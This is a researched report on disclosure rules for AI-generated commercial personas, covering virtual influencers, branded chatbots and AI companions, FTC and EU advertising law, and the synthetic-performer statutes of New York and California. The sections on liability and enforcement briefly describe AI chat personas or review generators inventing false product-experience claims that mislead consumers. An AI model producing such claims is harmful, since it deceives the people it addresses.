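# Disclosure rules for synthetic commercial personas, from virtual influencers to AI companions

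## Synthetic personas that sell, and what a disclosure can reveal

A synthetic persona is a software-generated character, with a human-like face, voice or manner, that a business uses commercially. The best known are virtual influencers, which post on social media and promote products. Others appear in a single video advertisement, serve customers in a messaging app or act as a regular companion to one person. People can easily mistake these characters for humans with their own opinions, or forget that they represent a business. Lawmakers in several countries now require the businesses behind them to disclose certain facts. The facts worth disclosing depend largely on the kind of persona.

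### The kinds of persona

The virtual influencer began as animation work. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) dates the modern form to 23 April 2016, when an Instagram account called Miquela published its first post. Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou had made the character with computer-generated imagery but did not explain what it was, so followers had to guess. In April 2018, a staged "hack" of the account revealed that Miquela was the product of Brud, a Los Angeles start-up. By then the account had more than a million followers. Many stayed or arrived later, and *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026) puts the number at 2.5 million.

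Early characters like Miquela took a lot of labour because an artist had to model them in 3D software and render them frame by frame. Since 2023, generative image and video models have taken over most of that work. The operator now writes a brief (a name, an age, a city, a speciality such as fitness, a backstory) and adapts an image model using reference pictures, so the same face appears in hundreds of posts. Separate software synthesises the voice. A language model may draft the captions and, Rijo adds, the replies to private messages.

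Aitana López is a product of this newer method. The Clueless, a Barcelona agency, launched the character in 2023 as a pink-haired Spanish woman in her twenties. Kandangwa (2026), in *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media*, reports that it has 391,000 Instagram followers and its own skincare line. The agency's founder, Rubén Cruz, says he was tired of depending on human influencers with egos. He also says a well-known Latin American actor messaged Aitana to ask for a date. Both that story and the reported earnings come from Cruz, who sells the character's services. The earnings figures range from €4,000 to about $17,000 a month depending on the outlet, and nobody has audited them.

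A synthetic persona does not need an account or even a name. The August 2025 print edition of *Vogue* carried a two-page Guess advertisement with a blonde model that the firm Seraphinne Vallora had generated with AI, the first such model to appear in the magazine, according to Allison in *Her features are flawless*. That March, H&M had announced that 30 human models had agreed to let it make AI "digital twins" of them. Advertisers with smaller budgets can use a TikTok tool that turns images and a text prompt into a video of an avatar trying on clothes, according to The Hans India's *TikTok Introduces AI-Generated Influencer Ads That Mimic Real Creators*.

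Anonymous synthetic personas are also the easiest to pass off as real people. PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026) reports that a *Guardian* investigation in June 2026 found brands presenting AI-generated people as real customers describing their experiences, without telling viewers. Fraudsters use the same format. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven accounts that the British consumer group found selling dubious "handmade" goods, some of them apparently through AI-generated characters. The accounts' videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views.

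The branded chatbot with a face is older than all of these. Magazine Luiza, a Brazilian retail chain known as Magalu, introduced a character called Lu in 2003 as an online replacement for its shop assistants, and Axios (2026) now ranks Lu as the most followed non-human influencer in the world. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that Lu has 7.8 million Instagram followers and that a sponsored post brings in an estimated $34,320, with clients including Adidas, Samsung and Maybelline. Axios estimates the yearly income from such posts at $2.5 million. The two estimates are consistent if Lu's account publishes about 73 sponsored posts a year.

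Lu has recently returned to serving customers individually. On WhatsApp, AI language models now speak as Lu, take questions by text, voice or photograph, recommend products based on the customer's preferences and shopping history, and complete the sale inside the chat. WhatsApp Business' *Creating an AI-enabled conversational commerce experience at scale with WhatsApp* reports a conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy) three times that of Magalu's app and website over six weeks in late 2025. The figure is self-reported, and it does not show that the conversation caused the extra sales, since people who answer a shop's message on WhatsApp may already have been more likely to buy. The channel's scale is easier to accept. The business news site NeoFeed reports 3 million unique users by the end of 2025, and De Blasi (2026), in *IA vai transformar a jornada de compra no varejo*, reports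 more than R$100 million in sales through the channel by July 2026, though the sales figure comes from Magalu and appeared in an outlet with ties to the company.

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed to keep up a personal relationship with a user over many sessions. Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, was an early one. Meta launched 28 AI characters in September 2023 and in July 2024 opened AI Studio, where users in the United States could make their own. A companion is a commercial persona even if it sells only its own subscription, because the operator earns money for as long as the user keeps the relationship going. The operator therefore has a financial interest in how the character behaves.

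Spending on synthetic personas is hard to estimate because the better figures cover wider categories. IAB (2026), the trade body for online advertising in the United States, reports 18% growth in advertising spending on social media creators, most of whom are human. Its annual report combined market data with a survey of over 450 advertising buyers. IAB has also tracked the share of video advertisements that use generative AI. Its first figure, in EMARKETER's *Nearly 40% of video ads will use genAI by 2026, says IAB*, was 22% in 2024. By July 2025, Marketing Dive was reporting 30%, and buyers expected 39% in 2026. These percentages include every advertisement built or enhanced with the technology, whether it changed a background or invented an actor. They are therefore an upper limit on the share that uses synthetic people, which is probably much lower.

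### One message to many people, or a conversation with one

Everyone who sees a post in a feed gets the same picture and caption, so a journalist or a rival company can look at exactly what customers saw. Any label the advertiser attaches appears wherever the post does.

In a conversation with a synthetic persona, the software composes each reply when the customer's message comes in, using what that customer has written so far, so the next customer gets a different reply. Outsiders do not see these replies. A notice at the top of the chat may be a hundred messages back by the time the persona makes a recommendation, and nobody can check the wording of that recommendation beforehand because it does not exist yet. As the chat continues, the customer gives the software more to use, such as a budget, a bad week at work or an objection to the price. A tuned persona is one whose words, manner or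 offers adapt to what its operator knows or infers about one user.

Some advertising falls between the two. In the IAB's survey, video advertisers' most common reason for using generative AI was to tailor advertisements to specific audiences, at 42%. Each audience gets its own version, but the advertiser finishes that version before anyone sees it, and a thousand people may watch the same one. A single character can also do both kinds of selling. Lu endorses trainers to millions on Instagram and sells refrigerators to individual households on WhatsApp. A virtual influencer does something similar if its operator uses a language model to answer private messages.

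Mara is an invented example of a persona that is both a virtual influencer and an AI companion. A skincare brand owns this photorealistic AI character. Its account posts advertisements in a feed, where some followers mistake the face for a real woman's. The character also chats privately with followers, remembers what they say about their skin and their lives, and recommends the brand's products. Companies already have the technology to do all of this. Aitana López has a skincare line, and Lu sells in private chats with access to the customer's shopping history.

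### Four things to disclose

The brand behind Mara could disclose four different things to a follower. The table gives an example sentence for each.

| Kind | What people learn | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial disclosure | That the message is paid for, and by whom | "Advertisement: the company that makes this serum owns this account." |
| Identity disclosure | That the speaker or performer is artificial | "Mara is not a real person. Software generated this face and this reply." |
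| Intent disclosure | What the operator has instructed the system to get them to think or do | "This assistant has instructions to sign you up for a monthly subscription." |
| Personalisation disclosure | Which facts or inferences about them shape what they see or hear | "You are getting this offer because you wrote in March that your skin flares up when you sleep badly." |

A business can make any one of these disclosures and leave out the rest. Readers of *Vogue*, for example, could easily recognize the Guess spread as an advertisement, and the small print at the top of the page added an identity disclosure of sorts. According to the photography magazine Aperture, it read "Produced by Seraphinne Vallora on AI," which names a firm and a technique but leaves the reader to work out that the woman in the dress does not exist. Aitana López's Instagram biography is vaguer still, with the phrase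 "virtual soul" and a link to the agency.

Commercial disclosure is mostly the simplest of the four for a human influencer with a single sponsor. It is more complicated for a synthetic persona because the seller may own the persona. Adidas pays a fee when it sponsors a post by Lu, but no fee changes hands when Lu recommends something from the catalogue of its owner, Magalu, even though that commercial tie is closer than any sponsorship. Mara is always in the second position, so a "paid partnership" tag on Mara's posts would be misleading because it suggests an agreement between two parties.

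A follower who knows that a skincare brand owns Mara can guess that the brand wants sales, but would learn more from an intent disclosure. The chat's instructions might be to clear old stock, to move buyers of single bottles onto a subscription, or simply to keep the follower talking, and a person would want to respond differently to each. The goal may also have little to do with any one purchase. Miquela's account has posted in support of Black Lives Matter, and Durante argues that corporations, because they own these characters, manage the values the characters promote for commercial appeal. People read an advertising label as being about a product, so followers would learn very little from one about how those values are managed.

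Personalisation disclosure is of almost no use on a post that every follower sees, but in the chat it could change with every message. It is also the disclosure that people might find unpleasant to read, because an honest version would include the brand's guesses about them as well as the facts they volunteered.

### Why a disclosure might work

The usual reason to expect any of these sentences to make a difference comes from consumer psychology. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. In their model, an agent tries to persuade a target, who has goals too and takes an active part in the exchange. Over years of dealing with salespeople and advertisements, targets build a working theory of what sellers want and how they try to get it. This is persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness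 that someone is trying to persuade them, and how.

The textbook outline *Persuasion and attitude change* lists what that theory contains. People hold beliefs about the marketer's goals and tactics, the psychological processes those tactics rely on, and their own goals in coping with attempts to persuade them. They also judge whether a tactic works and whether it is fair.

Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you changes how you interpret what they say. Suppose a woman in a shop tells a customer that a coat suits him. He takes it as a kind remark until he notices her staff badge. He then hears it as a step towards a sale and gives it less weight as evidence about the coat, though he may still buy it. Friestad and Wright were describing how people cope with persuasion, which includes going along with it when they want the product and revising their opinion of the seller. So a disclosure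 can succeed without putting anybody off. It should let people give the message the weight they would have given it if they had understood the situation from the start.

*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes a large body of work in psychology, advertising and other fields that grew out of the 1994 article. Campbell and Kirmani qualified the article's idea in 2000, arguing that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Both conditions matter in private chat. Someone busy describing a skin problem to a sympathetic listener is not thinking about sales targets, and has less attention left to consider the listener's motive.

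If this account is right, a disclosure should help only when it gives people information they did not already have. A customer who has watched the woman work the till all morning learns nothing from her staff badge. Similarly, "this is an advertisement" adds little on an account with the brand's name at the top, but a great deal on a video of a supposedly satisfied customer. "This character is artificial" would be useful to an actor hoping for a date with Aitana López, but few people would need it about Nobody Sausage, an animated sausage with 22.1 million followers.

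Identity disclosure fits the model awkwardly even when followers did not already know the persona was synthetic. A follower who learns that Mara is software has learned something about the agent but still has to infer a motive. Some may ask who runs the software and what they want, while others may reason that a machine earns no commission and has no vanity, and conclude that its advice is impartial. The theory allows both responses, so a regulator cannot use it to predict whether an identity label will make people more careful.

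People probably know least about intent and personalisation. They learned how selling works mostly from human salespeople, who forget things and have other customers waiting, and from advertisements that were the same for everybody. A follower who has chatted with Mara for two months may well have worked out that a skincare company is behind the account. But the follower cannot tell from the chat that a remark about bad sleep in March produced the offer in May.

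## Disclosing who pays: the FTC Endorsement Guides and their EU counterpart

Advertising law required commercial disclosure before synthetic personas existed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, is the main enforcer in the United States. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in general terms. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies that prohibition to advertisements that rely on someone's recommendation.

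To follow the Guides, an advertiser has to work out whether a message is an endorsement and whose it is. If the endorser has a tie to the seller that the audience would not expect, someone has to disclose it where people will see it. Synthetic personas complicate most of these steps.

### Endorsers and spokespersons

The Guides count a promotional message as an endorsement if consumers will probably take it to express the views, findings or experience of somebody other than the advertiser. An explicit recommendation isn't required. In one of the FTC's examples, a famous golfer hits drives with a recognisable brand of ball. In another, a game developer pays a student to live-stream its new game, and the student's apparent enjoyment is enough. But a commercial in which one anonymous shopper praises a detergent to another is not an endorsement, because viewers can tell the scene is fiction.

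Since July 2023, an endorser under the FTC's Endorsement Guides "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution." The FTC explained why it added "appear to be" in the notice that adopted the new text, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). One commenter had asked the agency to state that the phrase covered virtual endorsers. Another called it ambiguous and wanted the FTC to name virtual influencers if it meant them. The agency answered that the wording was clear and was meant to cover more than virtual influencers, including the writers of fake reviews and organisations that do not exist. The term "virtual influencer" therefore appears in the FTC's explanation but not in the Guides.

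The new wording rules out the argument that software cannot endorse anything because it has no opinions. The Guides include a similar case, a "dog influencer" with a social media account and many followers. If a manufacturer sends the dog's owner coupons for a year's worth of dog food and asks to see the brand in the dog's feed, the resulting posts are endorsements. The FTC reaches this conclusion without discussing whether the dog has an opinion of the food.

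A company can still have a character deliver its message without creating an endorsement. The FTC's example is an announcer who praises a drug company's pain remedy and whom viewers know only as the company's spokesperson. The announcer speaks for the company and does not claim any personal experience or opinion. A racing driver who praises a brand of tyre is endorsing it, because viewers know the driver for racing and assume that the praise is sincere. An actor who calls a home gym the best machine they have ever tried is also endorsing it, but the same actor can explain which muscles it exercises and how to order one without making an endorsement.

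In *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*, a commentary on the 2023 revision, the lawyer Nolan concludes that virtual influencers are endorsers unless they are spokespersons. That exception could be large. Under the American test, Lu would be a spokesperson when recommending a refrigerator from Magalu's catalogue, since shoppers know the character as the shop's own. A sponsored post by Lu for Adidas is harder to classify, because some followers may see an ordinary advertisement while others may think that Lu, or the people behind Lu, liked the shoes.

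Owning the character does not by itself qualify a brand for the exception, because the test is what the audience understands. A photorealistic woman with a first name, a home city and a morning routine does not look like a company announcer. To make her a spokesperson, the brand would have to make its connection to the character obvious, which is most of what a commercial disclosure does. A label saying only that the character is artificial would not be enough, since viewers may still believe that an independent studio chose the product. A spokesperson's factual claims must also be true, because they are the company's own.

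### Unexpected ties and how to disclose them

A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller, such as payment or ownership, that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Under the Guides, it must be disclosed when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it. A film star in a television commercial does not have to disclose the fee because viewers assume there is one. A doctor who praises an anti-snoring product in a commercial does not have to disclose an ordinary fee either, but must disclose owning part of the company. A doctor who praises the product on social media must disclose even an ordinary fee, because people may take the post for an independent professional opinion.

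The Guides' nearest example to a persona owned by the seller is an employee of a robot manufacturer who promotes its new product in an online community without mentioning the job. The disclosure need not give every detail of the connection, but it must tell people enough to judge its significance. The FTC also warns against partial disclosures. A reviewer who mentions getting a 99-cent app for free, but omits the $50 that came with it, implies that there was no other reward. By the same reasoning, a "paid partnership" tag is inadequate on an account that the brand owns.

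The disclosure must also be "clear and conspicuous," meaning difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, it has to be unavoidable. The FTC gives several examples of influencers who fall short:

- One discloses the payment only on a profile page.
- Another puts it behind a link labelled "more," although the endorsement is visible without clicking.
- A third relies on the platform's own disclosure tool, which shows small white text on a light background for five seconds.

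Like a disclosure on a profile page, the link to the agency in Aitana López's biography would fail as a commercial disclosure because people who see a single post in their feed may never visit the account.

In a video, the disclosure has to be made in the same medium as the claim. If the persona praises the product both in speech and on screen, the Guides call for both a spoken and an on-screen disclosure. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which has a similar definition, explains that people watch videos with the sound off or listen without looking at the screen.

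None of the examples in the Guides involves a chatbot, so it is less clear what "unavoidable" means in a conversation, where the opening notice may be out of sight by the time the persona recommends a serum. The FTC's examples suggest that the disclosure belongs near the recommendation, and an operator could easily have the software add one there. When an advertisement targets people who speak a particular language and cannot read English, the FTC judges the disclosure from their point of view. If it applied the same reasoning to a private chat, the relevant audience could be a single user, and a notice that most adults understand might not be clear enough for a lonely fifteen-year-old.

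### Who is liable

Advertisers are liable for misleading claims in endorsements and for failing to disclose unexpected connections with endorsers, sometimes even when the endorser is not liable. Under the Guides, advertisers should instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. One commenter on the draft revision called the monitoring expectation unreasonable and unnecessary, but the FTC disagreed. Good monitoring makes enforcement less likely but does not rule it out.

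Human endorsers can be liable too, for example if they falsely claim to have used a product. A synthetic persona is not a legal person, so responsibility falls on the businesses behind it. An agency such as The Clueless, which owns a character and could rent it to brands, might count as the endorser or as an intermediary. In either role it could be liable for representations that it knew or should have known were deceptive.

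In one of the FTC's examples, an advertiser asks an influencer to try a body lotion and post a video about it. The influencer says the lotion cures eczema, although the advertiser provided no material suggesting that it treats skin conditions. The advertiser is liable if it cannot substantiate the claim. A language model answering private messages could make up the same claim, and the brand would have no influencer to share liability. The brand would also have to find the claim among thousands of replies, though it can keep a copy of each one and screen replies before sending them, which is harder to do with a human influencer's live video.

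### Claims of experience

Even with correct commercial disclosures, a persona's claims about itself can be deceptive. Under the Guides, endorsements must reflect the endorser's honest opinions or experience. If an advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been a genuine user at the time of the endorsement. A radio presenter who describes enjoying a coffee maker every morning, but has used it only at the manufacturer's demonstration, is deceiving listeners.

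A synthetic persona has no skin on which to test a cream, so a caption such as "three weeks in and my redness is gone" is false when the persona posts it. Adding "#ad" discloses who paid for the claim but does not make it true.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's watchdog, took this position in 2026. The industry founded the NAD in 1971 to review advertising claims. It is part of the non-profit BBB National Programs and relies on voluntary compliance. In *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, Protzmann (2026), an NAD attorney, writes that a synthetic performer cannot claim to be human or to speak from actual experience. An "AI-generated" label cannot fix such a claim, because a disclosure can clarify a claim but cannot contradict its main message. In August, MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quoted an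 NAD vice president as saying that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product." The article followed a *New York Times* video report that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans.

These comments follow closely from the Guides, though they are not rulings on particular advertisements and the NAD is not a court. It is hard to think of a good defense for a persona that claims to have used a cream.

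An advertiser might try to avoid the problem by having the persona relay a real customer's experience. In 2024 the FTC confirmed that its rule on testimonials does not stop an actor from portraying a real customer, and the same might apply to a generated actor. Beauty products raise a further difficulty because the Guides treat an endorsement as deceptive if it uses someone else's image in a way that misrepresents a material attribute of the real endorser. Their example is an acne treatment whose website puts truthful testimonials beside stock photographs of people with nearly perfect skin. A generated face with no pores would misrepresent the results in the same way.

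Statements of pure opinion are harder to judge. "I love the texture" makes no medical claim, but a synthetic persona has never felt the cream. A literal reading of the honest-opinion requirement would bar such a persona from endorsing anything unless a real person held the opinion, but the FTC has not gone that far. One way to reconcile the texts is to treat the persona's opinion as that of the people who run it. If the seller owns the persona, "I love this" would then mean only that the company likes its own product.

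### Whether the Guides require an identity disclosure

The FTC's Endorsement Guides do not require advertisers to disclose that an endorser is artificial. The closest provision covers advertisements that present people as "actual consumers," and it requires the advertiser either to use actual consumers or to clearly disclose that the people shown are not. A disclosure such as "Not an actual customer" would satisfy that provision whether the person shown was a hired actor or computer-generated.

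So a photorealistic persona could post under the Guides without any identity label, provided that the brand disclosed its ownership and the posts made no false claims about the persona's experience or about its being human. The FTC could still bring a case under Section 5 if it could show, from the facts of the particular advertisement, that viewers mistook the persona for a human and that this mattered to their decision. New York partly fills this gap with a separate statute on synthetic performers, in force since 9 June 2026.

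### The rule that carries penalties

The Guides are not binding. They are the FTC's interpretation of Section 5, which it publishes to help businesses comply voluntarily. Ignoring them does not break a regulation or carry a fine in itself, so the agency has to prove that the particular practice was unfair or deceptive under the statute. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court also removed the agency's main shortcut to refunds for consumers.

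The FTC adopted its 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials, Part 465, partly to get around these limits. The rule has been in force since 21 October 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Courts decide how to count violations. If a court counted false testimonials in 1,000 private chats as 1,000 violations, the maximum would be about $53 million, though courts can set much lower amounts.

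Under Part 465, a business may not create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents any of the following, expressly or by implication:

- that the person giving it exists
- that the person has used the product
- what the person's experience of it was

A business also may not spread such a testimonial about its own products if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. The ban on creating one applies regardless of what the business knew or should have known, although the FTC Act has a separate knowledge test for civil penalties.

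An earlier draft would have banned any testimonial by someone "who does not exist." Two trade associations objected that this would prohibit harmless speech such as satirical reviews. The FTC was unsure how many satirical reviews were at risk, but it recognised that the draft could also have unintentionally banned virtual influencers. It therefore limited the prohibition to material misrepresentation, which covers a generated "customer" who passes for a real one but not an openly artificial character giving its sponsor's message.

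The rule therefore gives businesses an indirect reason to make an identity disclosure. A realistic face giving a testimonial may imply that a real person stands behind it, and a prominent label can remove that implication. But the label does not correct a claim to have used the product, which is a separate violation. The definition of a consumer testimonial covers any "advertising or promotional message," with no requirement that it be public, so a persona's private messages can qualify. (A consumer review, by contrast, has to appear on a website or platform.)

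Part 465 is much narrower than the Guides on commercial disclosure. It requires disclosure only from company insiders, such as managers and employees, and the FTC states that it does not cover an ordinary influencer's brand deal. A court could decide either way on a seller's own persona, because no human insider appears in the post, but an employee may have written it or set up the software that did. For most virtual influencers, the duty to disclose payment therefore still comes from Section 5 and the Guides.

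### Enforcement up to December 2026

The FTC was slow to use Part 465. Its first widely known step came on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies without naming them publicly. DLA Piper (2025) took the letters as a sign that the agency would look for violations of the rule specifically, instead of acting only when it found them in other investigations.

That same month, the FTC reopened one of its earlier AI cases on its own initiative and cancelled its 2024 consent order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tools included a generator of consumer reviews. DLA Piper calls such a step exceptionally rare. According to the complaint, the tool invented detailed claims unrelated to what the user typed in, so anyone who posted the result would be posting a false review. The cancellation reduces the pressure on companies that sell tools for making fake testimonials, but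 a brand that publishes a fake testimonial is still subject to Part 465.

The first public actions under the rule came in spring 2026, and National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes two. In April the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as a way to make children and teenagers taller. The FTC challenged the health claims and also alleged that the company had rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and created fake social media profiles to leave praise on its own pages. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had advertised fictitious local repair businesses and given them five-star reviews.

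The TruHeight profiles are the closest of these to synthetic personas because they were invented people who praised a product. They show that the FTC will apply its rule to fake identities on social media as well as to review pages. The allegations did not concern a branded AI character with its own following, so it is unclear how the agency would treat one that labels itself artificial but talks about its skin.

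Newsroom America reports two larger disputes in autumn 2026 that also involved reviews. In October, the FTC accused Digital Forensics, which sold help to sextortion victims, of using deceptive reviews and falsely promising assistance. In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, suppressed negative reviews. Smaller disputes may never reach the FTC, because competitors can take them to the NAD and consumers can sue under state law.

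### Hidden advertising in the European Union

The EU's main law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Unlike the Guides, it is binding. Member states must write it into national law, which their own authorities and courts enforce.

Under Article 7 of the directive, a trader commits a misleading omission by failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice, if the failure is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This does not apply if the context already makes the intent apparent, an exception similar to the American one for connections that the audience expects. But the European test covers any communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting a product, whether or not it contains an endorsement, so it makes little difference whether a brand's character is an endorser or a spokesperson.

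The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so regulators need not prove any effect on consumers. One entry covers editorial content that a trader has paid for without making this clear. In a 2021 case about the clothing retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice held that "paid" can include a benefit in kind, such as free use of photographs. Another entry, which fits a seller's own persona better, prohibits traders from posing as consumers or creating the false impression that they are not acting for business purposes. A 2019 amendment added false consumer reviews and endorsements to the list.

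The directive does not expressly require disclosure that a speaker is artificial. A regulator could argue that artificiality is material information, which traders may not leave out if the average consumer needs it to make an informed decision. The argument would be strong for a face cream, because buyers may treat the speaker's face as evidence that the cream works, and much weaker for a train ticket. The directive also prohibits misleading people about the results to expect from a product, which could cover flawless generated skin even if the post is clearly an advertisement.

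Journalists were looking into whether advertisements for the Kilo group's products had presented AI-generated people as real, according to a Lithuanian article from 15min, *Kas atsako už reklamos pažadus, kai juos skelbia DI sukurtas žmogus?* ("Who answers for an advertisement's promises when an AI-generated person makes them?").

### Mara's posts and messages

Suppose Mara's account posts a close-up with the caption "Three weeks on this serum and my redness is gone #ad." The tag does not reveal that the brand owns Mara, and the caption describes skin that does not exist. The brand could instead write, "From the company that makes this serum and owns this account: it contains niacinamide and costs $30." If those facts are true and the picture does not exaggerate the results, the post should satisfy the Guides even if it does not mention that Mara is artificial. In the private chat, the brand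 should repeat its ownership beside each recommendation and stop the software from writing "it worked for me." Neither the Guides nor the EU directive expressly requires the brand to disclose that it recommended the serum because the follower had mentioned sleeping badly.

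## Disclosing an artificial performer in an advertisement

New York was the first American state to make advertisers tell audiences that a performer is artificial. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026 as section 396-b of the General Business Law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's equivalent, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen and radio performers, backed both laws. Its members compete with generated performers for work, so the laws serve workers as well as consumers, which explains some of their details.

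In both states, a synthetic performer is roughly a realistic artificial human in an advertisement who is not recognisable as any real person. The definitions differ slightly, and almost all the other provisions differ too, so an advertisement can be legal in one state and illegal in the other.

### The two laws, clause by clause

The table compares the enacted texts, as published in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026). California's penalties come from older consumer law, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

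| | New York, § 396-b | California, SB 1050 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 9 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Synthetic performer | A digital asset, made or modified with generative AI or "a software algorithm," that is intended to look like a performance by a human who is not an identifiable real performer | A figure, voice or representation, made at least partly with generative AI, that gives a realistic impression of a performance by a human who is not an identifiable real person |
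| Media covered | Any medium, except audio advertisements | Audio, video and audiovisual advertisements, including online; still images are uncertain |
| Trigger | Any appearance, if the advertiser has actual knowledge of it | "Prominent" use: the performer (A) demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground, (B) delivers the narration or commercial message, or (C) illustrates or reacts to that narration or message |
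| Wording | Conspicuous, with no set wording | Clear and conspicuous, and close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted" |
| Exemptions | Advertisements for films, games and other expressive works that use the performer in a consistent way; AI used solely to translate a human performer | The same, plus accessibility features |
| Who is liable | A business that sells goods or services and creates an advertisement for them; never the medium that carries it | Anyone who creates the advertisement and causes its publication; the medium only if it keeps running the advertisement after receiving a court order |
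| Penalty | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for each later one | Up to $2,500 per violation in a civil case; also a misdemeanour |
| Enforcement | No enforcer named, and no express right for individuals to sue | Public prosecutors; people who lost money can seek an injunction and restitution |

New York explicitly exempts audio advertisements, and its definition also excludes them by covering only an "audiovisual and/or visual" performance. In California, Senator Angelique Ashby agreed in April 2026 to exclude audio-only advertisements from her bill, but amendments in June brought them back in, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

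SB 1050 does not specify a start date, so the default in California's constitution applies. An ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after its enactment. Ninety days from 16 September is 15 December, so the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Satellifacts' *les publicités produites par IA devront le mentionner* (2026), from the French trade press, also gives January 2027.

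It is less clear whether California's law covers photographs. Its definition of an advertisement starts with "any audio, video, or audiovisual message" and then adds broader terms, such as digital communications. If "audio, video, or audiovisual" limits those terms too, a still picture is not an advertisement under the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) supports that reading by describing the law as covering "any video or audio advertisement." On the other hand, the law's definition of a synthetic performer includes a purely "visual" performance, and its list of advertising media includes publishers. The Guess spread in *Vogue* would need a disclosure in New York today, but until a court rules, it is unclear whether it would need one in California.

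California's "prominently" test is also broader than some summaries suggest. *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (Jablon and Malouf, 2026) lists the first two cases but omits the third, in which the performer illustrates or reacts to the message. That case does not require the performer to be in the foreground. A generated shopper in the background who gasps at a price could therefore trigger the disclosure requirement, while one who only walks past would not. In New York the passer-by might trigger it too, because section 396-b does not distinguish between leading performers and extras.

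New York's law has a different limit, requiring disclosure only when the advertiser has actual knowledge that an ad contains a synthetic performer. A brand that buys a finished video from an agency without learning that software generated the actors has no duty to disclose. The law firm Croke Fairchild notes in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) that a company's careful records of how it makes its ads can supply the knowledge that triggers the duty. The firm recommends keeping them anyway, partly because courts dislike deliberate ignorance.

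Both laws leave a gap for agencies. New York's duty applies to a business that creates an advertisement for the things it sells, which describes the brand but not an agency working for it. California's applies to a person who creates an advertisement "and" causes its publication, so when an agency makes a video that a brand then posts, perhaps neither has done both. A court would probably treat a brand that commissions a video as its creator, since otherwise any advertiser could avoid the law by hiring someone else to make the video. Until a court rules, brands and agencies will decide by contract who adds the label.

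Both states treat broadcasters and platforms leniently. New York's enacted law exempts them outright. The law firm Reed Smith warned publishers that they would have five days to remove an unlabelled advertisement after receiving notice, but Croke Fairchild traces that rule to an earlier draft.

Neither law settles how to count violations. Suppose a brand runs 100 versions of one video without a disclosure. If each version is a violation, New York's penalty is $1,000 plus 99 times $5,000, or $496,000, and California's maximum is $250,000. If the whole campaign is one violation, the penalty is $1,000 in New York and at most $2,500 in California, both very small amounts for a large advertiser.

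Croke Fairchild expects New York's attorney general to enforce section 396-b under the office's general powers. As of 31 August 2026, the firm knew of no guidance from the attorney general and no major lawsuit challenging the law. In California, the Assembly committee expected public prosecutors to bring nearly all the cases.

### A duty that does not depend on deception

Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an advertiser has to disclose a connection because the audience would otherwise misunderstand the endorsement. The state laws require an advertiser to disclose a synthetic performer (in California, only if it is prominent enough) even if no viewer was fooled or would have cared. A prosecutor therefore does not need a consumer survey or an expert witness to prove that people mistook the performer for a human.

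This makes the rule much easier to enforce, but it was the main complaint of the businesses that opposed SB 1050. In June 2026 a coalition led by the technology trade group TechNet (2026) asked the legislature to require disclosure only where the performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material to the product. Otherwise, it argued, labels would appear on so many harmless advertisements that people would learn to ignore them. Its examples were blurry figures in the background and a generated hand modelling a product.

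The coalition also asked for:

- 30 days to correct a mistake before anyone could sue
- protection for companies that decided in good faith that they did not need a label
- a $25,000 cap on civil penalties
- an end to private lawsuits

The legislature gave it none of these, but did add the "prominently" test, which deals with the blurry figures, and the exemption for accessibility features. It also dropped a requirement to place the label close to the performer. The final votes were 40 to 0 in the Senate and 66 to 7 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026).

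Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* makes a similar objection by comparing generated performers with actors. California does not require every advertisement to disclose that the people in it are actors. Advertisers use phrases such as "actor portrayal" when a scene looks like a real customer describing their experience. The think tank would require the new label only in such scenes.

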